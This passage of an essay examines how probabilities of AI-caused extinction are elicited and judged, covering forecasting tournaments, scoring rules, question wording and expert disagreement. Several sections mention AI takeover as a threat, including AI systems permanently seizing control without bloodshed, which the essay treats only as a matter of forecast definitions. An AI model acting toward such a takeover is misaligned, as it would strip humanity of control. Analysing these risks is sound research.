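The test could also have missed a real connection. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to count as significant. And 38 questions measure skill only roughly, because luck affects everyone's score and several of the questions followed the same trend in AI. Luck shrinks the correlation that researchers observe:

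observed correlation = true correlation × √*r*,

where *r* is the correlation between people's scores on one set of 38 questions and their scores on another set like it. Suppose *r* is 0.3, and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.25. (Both numbers are invented.) The organisers would then expect to observe a correlation of about 0.14, too small to count as significant.

The tournament's groups also differed in skill by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is too little for a good test. If short-range skill affects beliefs about catastrophe, researchers would be more likely to see the effect among people who range from poor forecasters to excellent ones.

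The XPT results therefore do not rule out a weak connection between short-range skill and beliefs about risk. But anyone who cites superforecasters' records as a reason to prefer 0.38% needs evidence that those records matter for this question, and the tournament did not provide any.

### Forecasts over ten years or more

A better test of the inference would be to check how old forecasts that looked decades ahead turned out. Muehlhauser tried this and found it hard to learn much. Many were too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

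Even the precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can check whether the forecasters were well calibrated. They also usually lacked a baseline for comparison, such as a simple extrapolation or the guesses of ordinary educated people. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the most prominent exercises never went back to check the results. He also commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, which had some of the same problems.

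Tetlock had said there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and occasional lucky hits. He later published some evidence in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which graded forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of them resolved in 2022.

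The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in the 1997 round only, that particular borders would change. The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked on the subject professionally, and compared them with well-educated people from other fields.

| | Spread of nuclear weapons | Changes to borders |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters in 1988 (experts) | 13 (4) | not asked |
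| Forecasters in 1997 (experts) | 34 (11) | 34 (9) |
| Share of cases in which change came within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The nuclear experts did clearly better than the non-experts. They also beat a rule that gave every country the actual average rate of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. They were already slightly ahead over five years, with a Brier score of 0.02 against 0.03, and their accuracy declined more slowly over longer periods. This is some evidence that skill can carry over from short horizons to long ones within a single subject.

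The experts had no advantage on borders, and both groups' errors there grew over time about two and a half times as fast as their errors on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this may be because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political scientists know of no equally reliable principles for predicting when a region will secede. AI catastrophe seems more like the borders case, since it would depend on politics and on machines that even their developers don't fully understand.

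The study was small, and its authors openly acknowledge its faults. They chose subjects that change slowly so that forecasters would have a chance of being right. The forecasters had about a minute for each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and were told to answer zero if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Estimates of 0.38% and 3% would therefore both be recorded as zero, so the study can't show whether anyone is good at telling such probabilities apart.

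It did show one way a good short-range forecaster can go wrong over longer periods. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening in any five years, it has a 19% chance over ten years and 41% over 25. Forecasters who started at 10% or more mostly raised their later figures too little, although the nuclear experts came closest to getting this right. The calculation is harder for AI, because the yearly risk will probably change as the technology does.

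The closest parallel to AI catastrophe was a question about whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The 1997 group answered it for periods of up to a century, and the table gives the average forecasts.

| Nuclear weapon used within | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the experts scored better because they had given lower figures. Trusting the experts more for this reason barely changes a reader's estimate for the rest of the century, because the two groups' forecasts for 50 and 100 years are nearly the same. The experts' lead on this question also depends on a single stretch of history. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the other group's 0.73.

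Tetlock and colleagues describe a debate between sceptics of long-range forecasting and a more hopeful school they call Meliorists. The Meliorists argue that someone who gives the best forecasters' records no weight must be certain that the world has changed so abruptly that past accuracy is no longer informative. That is a fair point, but giving those records a little weight doesn't change the estimated risk much. Suppose a reader thinks the right probability of extinction is either 0.38% or 3%, with equal chances. The reader's estimate is then about 1.7%. If the reader raises the chance that 0.38% is right to 60% because of superforecasters' earlier record, the estimate falls only to about 1.4%.

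Metaculus has many more forecasts than Tetlock's study, over shorter periods. The blogger niplav analyzed Metaculus forecasts and found that they become less accurate as the time until resolution grows. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since people know more about an election a week beforehand than a year beforehand. Metaculus opened in 2015, so its record can't be used to judge the accuracy of forecasts over several decades.

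In 2022, Metaculus ran a tournament that asked forecasters to predict the same statistics 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. This design prevents a long-range forecast from looking good merely because its subject was easier, but the 10-year answers won't be available until 2032. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, an online essay, objects that long-range tournament forecasts "read more like opinion polls" than predictions, because so many events could change the outcome. But in the forecasts about nuclear weapons, people who knew the subject could tell which countries were likely to build a bomb, even though many unexpected events took place between 1997 and 2022.

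### How many cases it would take

The difficulty with rare events would remain even if forecasters' skill lasted for decades. If a large number of planets like ours each developed AI independently over the same period, the superforecasters would expect AI to cause extinction on 0.38% of them, and the experts would expect 3%. Suppose an observer who at first finds the two figures equally plausible wants to visit enough planets to favour one figure by 20 to 1.

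The superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%, so each planet that survives shifts the odds towards the superforecasters by a factor of 99.62/97, or about 1.027. Each extinction shifts the odds towards the experts by a factor of 3/0.38, or about 7.9.

To combine many planets, the observer multiplies these factors, which is the same as adding their logarithms. If *p* is the right probability and *q* the wrong one, the average amount that each planet adds in favour of the right one is the *expected log-likelihood ratio*:

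*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

If the experts are right, this is

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.0038) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.9962) ≈ 0.036.

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing that by the amount per planet gives the number of planets needed.

| Right probability | Expected log-likelihood ratio per planet | Planets needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0361 | about 83 |
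| 0.38% | 0.0187 | about 160 |

These are averages, and the observer could reach the wrong conclusion by chance. If 3% is right, there is still an 8% chance that none of the first 83 planets suffers an extinction. The evidence would then favour the superforecasters' wrong figure by about nine to one.

The numbers are large because the event is rare as well as because the forecasters disagree. Two forecasters who gave 5% and 40% to more common events would also differ by a factor of eight, but it would take only about nine cases to separate them if 5% was right, and five or six if 40% was. (Narayanan and Kapoor needed far more questions in their example because they scored forecasters on ordinary questions, few of which concern rare events.)

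Estimates of the probability of AI extinction can't be checked against many independent cases, because there is only one planet. Dividing it into countries doesn't help, since an AI system capable of killing everyone in France would probably kill people in other countries too. Dividing the century into years doesn't help much either, because the AI systems of 2060 may be nothing like those of 2030, and a year without catastrophe under weak systems is little evidence about strong ones. Anyone who checks the record will also find no extinctions, whichever estimate is right, because an extinction would leave nobody to check.

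Smaller AI disasters are likely to be more frequent, and people would survive to record them, so forecasters could build a track record on accidents that kill 50 people, for example. But the superforecasters and experts disagree about whether such failures could grow until they killed everyone, and forecasters can be very good at predicting the number of small accidents without knowing whether one could grow that large.

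### Whether researchers have better evidence

Researchers have no better evidence of long-range skill than forecasting tournaments do, so their own estimates don't deserve more trust on that basis. Carlsmith's figure is a single probability about 2070. The scores that Cotra and the AI Futures Project gave themselves cover months or a few years, and mostly concern what AI systems can do. Anyone who treats those scores as evidence about extinction also has to assume that skill carries over to distant and rare events.

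Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith and Cotra worked on their estimates, knew about this problem. Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts partly because the organisation relied on long-range forecasts to decide on grants, but he found no study that settled how accurate such forecasts tend to be. He wrote that the organisation would keep recording its own forecasts with probabilities, so that it might eventually learn how feasible long-range forecasting is.

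Grace and colleagues, who surveyed AI researchers, see signs in their own survey and earlier ones that respondents are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions. They add that averages of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate. They say researchers' forecasts should be one source of evidence alongside trends in hardware and AI abilities, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters.

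Researchers can reply that readers can judge their arguments without a track record. This is true of the steps in Carlsmith's argument but much less true of his percentages, and his 5% depends on both. If he had given the same reasons but put the third premise at 20% instead of 40%, his total would have halved, and few readers could have said which figure the reasons supported.

The results on nuclear weapons give more support to researchers' own estimates, since they show that people who know a subject well can sometimes forecast it better than outsiders 25 years ahead. When the experts thought a country more likely than not to acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. They also gave lower probabilities of nuclear war over the next 25 years than the non-experts did. Their success is a reason to take specialists seriously, but it did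 not come from seeing more danger, so it gives no reason to assume that the more worried group is right.

### What the questions resolving in 2030 could add

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. It covers US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who work or are looking for work, global temperatures, and how many international health emergencies will each kill at least 10,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether the people who did well on the earlier questions also do well over five to eight years, and whether those who forecast well over that longer period hold different views about existential risk.

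More questions would also make the correlation test more sensitive. In the invented example, scores on two sets of 38 questions had a correlation of 0.3. If the number of questions doubled in 2030 and the new ones were similar, the corresponding figure for the combined set would rise to about 0.46. The organisers would then expect to observe a correlation of about 0.17 instead of 0.14, just large enough to be significant if all 169 people had scores. With an expected correlation so close to the threshold, the test would still miss the connection almost half the time.

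One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the odds should shift towards the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of nine, whereas if he doesn't, they should shift towards the superforecasters' view by a factor of only about 1.09. Even a "yes" would not resolve much of the disagreement about extinction, because most of it remained when the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive.

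The catastrophe questions for 2030 will probably add much less evidence, because both groups thought an AI catastrophe by then very unlikely. If none happens, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.003.

People who disagree about the risk can also choose the questions themselves. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups, one of which put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. Those answers can be direct evidence about AI risk, so they can be useful even if general forecasting skill does not carry over to catastrophes. But they are only as useful as the participants' judgement about what each answer would mean, and nobody has a track record on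 that either.

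## How rewards and wording shape an elicited probability

Organisers can't check forecasts of extinction against past results. They can try to improve the answers by rewarding people for thinking hard and answering honestly, and by wording the question carefully, but both are difficult. In one survey of the public, changing the wording altered the typical answer by a far larger factor than the one separating superforecasters from experts.

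### Why an ordinary prize fails

Nobody could pay or collect a forecasting prize after human extinction. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*². The first term doesn't affect her because it applies only if extinction happens. The second term, (1 − *p*)*r*², is lowest when *r* is zero. If she cares only about the money, she should report 0% whether she believes the probability is 0.01% or 50%.

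A smaller disaster would leave survivors who could pay the forecasters, but the payment may come too late to influence what they report. Suppose that in 2022 an organiser promises each forecaster $1,000 in 2100, minus $1,000 times their Brier score. Someone who believes 3% but reports 0.38% would expect to receive about 70 cents less than if they had reported 3%. At 5% interest, 70 cents in 2100 is worth less than two cents in 2022, and most of the forecasters won't live to collect it.

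*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, notes that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that it is hard to find nearer events that could stand in for a distant catastrophe. It proposes that organisers also score forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the best-known method of this kind. The organiser picks forecasters with strong records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

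Suppose two teams of forecasters each try to predict the other's estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Neither knows what the other will say, but each knows that the other is skilled and is making the same kind of guess. The evidence about pandemics is the only thing both teams can use to match their answers. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* says the accurate answer becomes a *Schelling point*, a choice people can converge on without talking, as long as everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy.

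Karger and colleagues show that rewarding agreement can also lead people to converge on a lazy answer. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same number. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them are going to say zero, the third does best to say zero too, so all three can win without doing any work. Karger and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming that everybody knows at least one of them always does the work, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, since the XPT's participants argued for months and remained far apart.

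The argument for honesty has a similar weak point. In the paper's model, a forecaster cares about being right as well as about the prize, so her best report is a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from the others. If she has no reason to think the others see things differently, the two numbers are the same and she reports what she believes. But suppose she believes 3%, expects the others to say 1%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. Her best report is then

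¼ × 3% + ¾ × 1% = 1.5%.

Karger and colleagues answer that skilled forecasters have little reason to expect bias from other skilled forecasters. That is reasonable for oil prices but less so for human extinction from AI, where superforecasters and AI experts each know that the other group disagrees with them, and many think they know why the other group is wrong.

Forecasters also have an incentive to ignore private knowledge. Someone who has read an important article in a little-known language does better to disregard it if the other team probably hasn't seen it. To address this, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their numbers in advance, so the organiser should keep team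 membership secret or use more than two teams.

### Two experiments with reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly divided the participants into three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. The prizes went to the most accurate forecasters in one group, to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters in another, and to randomly chosen participants in the third.

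| Group | Typical error (lower is better) | Typical time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

The errors are medians, measured in standard deviations from the random-draw group's average. People who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people who tried to match reality, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reason to try. On a second measure, which also counted how well people described their uncertainty, the group trying to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group trying to match reality (−0.51 against −0.61).

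This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but the panel's forecasts in this experiment could be checked against real outcomes, unlike forecasts of extinction. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so they had a reason to predict the actual temperatures and case counts, and the group trying to match them had an indirect reason to do the same. When nobody can score the panel, the method depends on the panelists' good faith.

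The second experiment came closer to the intended use. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies or policy combinations would change the total. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. But they underestimated the deaths in both years. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by late September.

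The 2020 figure was within the range the forecasters thought plausible, and other people's projections at the time were similar. But both teams drew on published epidemiological models, medical research and news reports, so they could agree closely and still make the same mistake. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the low value they placed on banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to their favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, although the order they had in mind was stricter than most real ones.

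In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported a figure that differed from their real view, typically by about 15%. Forecasters would be more tempted to misreport their views on a subject with known camps.

The XPT's organisers avoided the temptation to blend one's own forecast with a prediction of what other people would say by asking participants for each separately. For dates after 2030, however, the reward for accuracy depended only on the prediction about others, so participants lost nothing if they were careless about their own forecasts. The published medians of 0.38% and 3% are medians of participants' own forecasts.

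### What the best predictors of other people believed

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk, not only AI. This supports the lower figures if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events. But if so, one might expect people with accurate short-range forecasts to have given lower figures too, and the organisers found no such link.

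In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues emphasise the mistakes of the most worried participants. Strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, and their own forecasts were unusually extreme for distant dates but not for near ones. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Sceptics forecasting for 2100 have the same freedom, so this could be a reason to discount low figures as well as high ones.

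Low forecasters may also appear better at predicting what others believe because of how the score measures error. People use their own opinions as a guide to what others think, so anyone with an unusual opinion will tend to predict badly. Suppose five people believe 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and each guesses that the group's median equals their own figure. The median is 1%, so the lowest guess is off by about one percentage point and the highest by 19. A score based on percentage points would rate the low forecasters as much better predictors, although nobody in the group knows more than anyone else. A score based on ratios would rate the lowest guess worst, because it is too low by a factor of 100, while the highest is too high by a factor of 20.

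Superforecasters also know each other's views from years of shared discussion, as Hadshar warned. Because the pattern could have so many ordinary causes, it is at most weak evidence that the lower figures are closer to the truth.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, a method in which participants answer a question and also predict how everyone else will answer it. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted, so the method doesn't penalise people for holding a minority view.

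Suppose participants are asked whether the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 1%. If 40% say yes, but on average they predicted that 25% would, "yes" is surprisingly common. In a slightly simplified version of Prelec's formula, everyone who said yes receives ln(40/25), or about 0.47 points, and everyone who said no receives ln(60/75), or about −0.22. Participants also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

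The method rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about how many others share it. Someone who thinks the answer is yes should expect more people to say yes than the average participant expects, and so should expect "yes" to earn the bonus. This holds only if participants start from similar assumptions about what other people believe. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

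The bonus can reward honest answers that are wrong. If a popular video had persuaded 40% of the group of something false and the rest hadn't heard of it, the people it persuaded would earn the bonus. A group of friends could also earn it by agreeing to say yes and predict that few people would.

Prelec and colleagues have also found a way to identify the correct answer when most people are wrong, which is to choose the answer that is more common than the group predicts. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many Americans say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect others to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more common than the group predicts, so the method correctly selects it. In the dispute about AI, both sides think they are the informed group. Worried researchers think sceptics haven't followed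 the argument, and sceptics think worried researchers have mistaken a good story for evidence.

### Settling on a later forecast

Organisers could instead pay forecasters according to a later group's estimate. They could ask today for the probability of extinction by 2100, then in five years pay each forecaster based on how close their answer was to a new panel's median. A prediction market could also settle on the panel's median, so traders would buy when they expected it to be above the current price.

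If a forecaster expects the later panel to be honest and to know everything she knows, her best prediction of its answer is her own probability today, because a current probability must equal the average of the possible later ones. She can also hope to be paid for her prediction.

But the later panel needs a reason to be honest too. If its pay depends on a third panel, and the third panel's on a fourth, no payment in the chain depends on whether AI kills anyone. A trader who expects pessimism to become fashionable should then buy, even if she thinks the pessimism is foolish. The economist John Maynard Keynes made this point in 1936 with an imaginary newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick, rather than those they find prettiest themselves.

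Extinction adds a difficulty of its own, because anyone who collects the payment has survived until then. Take a forecaster who shares the median views of the XPT's AI experts, a 1.1% chance of extinction by 2050 and a 3% chance by 2100. If the market settles on a panel's answer in 2050, she will be paid only if the first 1.1% hasn't happened. In that case she expects an honest panel to say

(3 − 1.1) / (100 − 1.1) ≈ 1.9%,

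so she should report 1.9% and not the 3% she believes. Settling after a year or two would make this error very small. It would also give the later panel less new information to work with.

### When a prediction about a panel looks like a probability

LEAP's organisers ran into a different problem in 2025, when they asked panelists to predict opinions. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that date, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. For rapid progress, the experts' average answer was 23%, which is a predicted share of panelists rather than a probability of rapid progress.

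The first version of the Forecasting Research Institute's report presented the panel's average answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, the institute changed the sentence to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". A careful panelist could give very different numbers for these two statements, even though they sound alike.

Take a panelist who believes rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks that if it happens, 90 of 100 panelists will recognise it, and that if it doesn't, 20 will choose "rapid" anyway. The institute scored answers by squared error, under which the best answer is the average of the possible results:

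0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36.

If the institute had used absolute error, the distance between forecast and result, her best answer would have been the median result. That is 20, because there is a 77% chance that the count will be 20. The table gives the best answers for people who share her view of the panel but have different beliefs about AI.

| Belief in rapid progress | Best answer, squared error | Best answer, absolute error |
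|---|---|---|
| 4% | 23 | 20 |
| 23% | 36 | 20 |
| 40% | 48 | 20 |
| 60% | 62 | 90 |

A panelist who reasoned this way and answered 23 would have believed rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. Probably very few panelists reasoned this way. The question and its descriptions filled more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted he had misread it. The average of 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can separate them.

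The institute's researchers defended asking forecasters to predict the panel's answers. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count how many panelists chose each description, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward good ones. Karger added that the format helps with stubborn people, because someone who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still give a useful prediction of what colleagues will say.

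These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't make the answer a probability. One panelist might say 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and expects the panel to recognise it, while another might say 50% because she expects the panel to split evenly whatever happens. If the institute also asked panelists for their own probability, it could distinguish these two views and still score the original answer. Karger also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. LEAP's later figures for AI catastrophe come from questions that asked for probabilities, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

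Critics also objected to the choice of descriptions. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes. A panelist who expected less progress had no lower option to choose. Undecided people may also have inferred from the list that no sensible person would expect less.

### Percentages and odds

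The largest known effect of wording comes from a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the XPT, which Williams describes in a post written with the institute. The respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they asked for odds, in the form "1 in how many", and gave examples of unlikely events for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

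An answer of 1 in 15 million is also hard to defend, so it may be no closer than 5% to what people believe. Superforecasters and experts in the XPT put the chance that natural causes alone will wipe out humanity by 2100 at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times as high. A person who writes "5%" and a person who writes "1 in 15 million" may both mean only that extinction is possible but very unlikely.

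The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader attributes the result to the format, because people see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. Another suspects the examples and suggests swapping them. One group would answer in percentages after reading that the lifetime chance of dying from lightning is 0.0003%. The other would answer in odds after reading that the chance of rolling a five is 1 in 6. If the first group gave lower answers, the examples would be the main cause.

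For AI risk, it matters more whether specialists and superforecasters would also change their answers. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who blamed the format agreed, but replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. Asking for odds might lower superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000. With those invented factors, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, so the two groups would nearly agree, with the experts slightly lower.

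Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are unlikely to give radically lower answers, because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher ones. That is a sensible guess, but someone can think about a danger for years without comparing it to a familiar small risk such as lightning. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison with experts or superforecasters. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, published two years after the tournament, Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's figures might be too high or too low.

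Organisers could improve their methods by asking first for a rough range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and only then for a number. They could also show people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% for a biological catastrophe and 0.8% for a natural pandemic has attributed four-fifths of the danger to nature, and may want to reconsider. These steps would help by making answers more consistent with each other, but consistent answers can still be a thousand times too high.

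### Tasks, occupations and dates

AI Impacts has tested how wording affects specialists' forecasts, mostly in questions about timing. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The gap was more than 60 years in all three editions of the survey, though the dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

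The questions differed in other ways that may explain some of the gap. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may make full automation seem further away.

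The team also compared two ways of asking when machines would reach a milestone. Half the researchers gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For the question about tasks, the probability reached 50% in 34 years with the first method and in 17 years with the second. The team doesn't know which method is more accurate and gave them equal weight, so the well-known date of 2047 depends partly on that weighting.

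Answers about extinction changed much less. Across four questions about extremely bad outcomes, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%. But researchers answered all four in percentages, so we can't tell how they would have answered in odds.

### Disasters that the definition leaves out

A precise definition makes a question easier to settle, but may exclude much of what people fear. In its project with 22 worried and sceptical participants, the Forecasting Research Institute defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. The researchers had wanted something closer to Ord's definition, but they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for a future in which people survive but humanity loses its potential.

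Under its definition, the question would resolve "no" if AI systems took permanent control but kept the economy growing and left most people alive. One reader of the results thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes that AI takeover might cause. Someone who agreed and put the chance of such a catastrophe at 20% should have answered 5%, the same as a sceptic who put the chance at 5% and thought every takeover would end in extinction.

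The same reader suggested asking whether AI systems could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. That wording would include a bloodless takeover, but judges would struggle to apply it because a powerful system that has so far harmed nobody may look much like an obedient one. They would also have to decide whether people had meant to hand over control.

### Which of these problems affect composed estimates

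Carlsmith published his own probabilities, so nobody has to infer them from a prediction about a panel, as they did with LEAP's scenario question. But he has no better reward for accuracy than the XPT's participants had. An author who wants colleagues to take a report seriously also has some reason to stay close to what they already believe, much as a participant in reciprocal scoring does.

The choice between percentages and odds probably matters less when an estimate is composed by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. All six of Carlsmith's figures lie between 40% and 95%, a range people are used to thinking in, and multiplying them gives the small total. This is an advantage over asking someone to choose directly between 5%, 0.1% and one in a million, although adding more steps can push the total down. It doesn't help a reviewer like Thorstad, whose total depends mostly on answers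 of 0.1% and 0.5%.

Ord's estimate suggests that stating probabilities as odds doesn't automatically make them tiny. *The Precipice* lists his figures in the form "1 in X", with AI at 1 in 10 and asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million. The public gave very low answers with the same format and a similar kind of comparison, but Ord still gave a high figure for AI. He is one person with a settled view, so this fits the guess that wording matters less to people who have already made up their minds.

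Definitions cause as much trouble for composed estimates as for elicited ones. Carlsmith's last two premises cover a bloodless takeover, but in loose terms. A composed estimate that borrows a survey's figure also depends on how the survey worded its question. An author who used the AI Impacts survey to estimate the probability that highly capable AI will arrive by 2070 would get a figure above 50% from the question about tasks and below 50% from the question about occupations.

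## Why forecasters and researchers still disagree after debate

The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions, so differences in wording can't explain why they disagreed. They argued for four months, with prizes for good explanations, and still ended with median probabilities of extinction from AI that differed by a factor of about eight. Karger and colleagues report that neither group materially changed the other's views.

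Suppose Alice puts a risk at 10% and Bob puts it at 1%, and each considers the other equally careful and well informed. Each figure is then a sign that the other person may have overlooked something, so they should move their estimates closer together even if neither can follow the other's reasoning. If they don't, they must think the other is less reliable on this question, or they aren't paying attention to each other.

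### What participants blamed

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought the organisers should have concentrated on a few important questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, instead of spreading the discussion over 59. He also met nobody in the tournament with much expertise in machine learning. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote his admission that he was partly at fault. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he was "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed with them.

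Sceptics complained about the same isolation. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, thought people worried about AI spent too much time with others who shared their views, working through doom scenarios that would have little to do with reality. Blake compared these scenarios to the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000.

Even with better teammates, the two groups might still have disagreed if they trust different kinds of evidence. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened, and no technology has wiped out humanity. Worried experts can accept that record but think it irrelevant to machines more capable than people. Their case depends on arguments about why AI is unlike earlier technologies, which a sceptic can follow and still give little weight because clever arguments about the future have often been wrong.

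Disagreement may also persist because of who takes part. People who volunteer to discuss extinction for months have probably already heard the usual objections, so hearing them again gives them little reason to change their minds.

If shallow debate was the main cause of the disagreement, forecasters should converge when they study one detailed argument closely or spend weeks discussing the question with someone who disagrees. Two projects in 2023 gave forecasters the chance to do this.

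### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each of its six premises. They worked alone at first, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform and made their final changes in May 2023. The table compares Carlsmith's original figures with the superforecasters' medians, which he reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

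| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
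| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** | **25** |
| **Overall probability they gave** | **5%** | **1%** | **5** |

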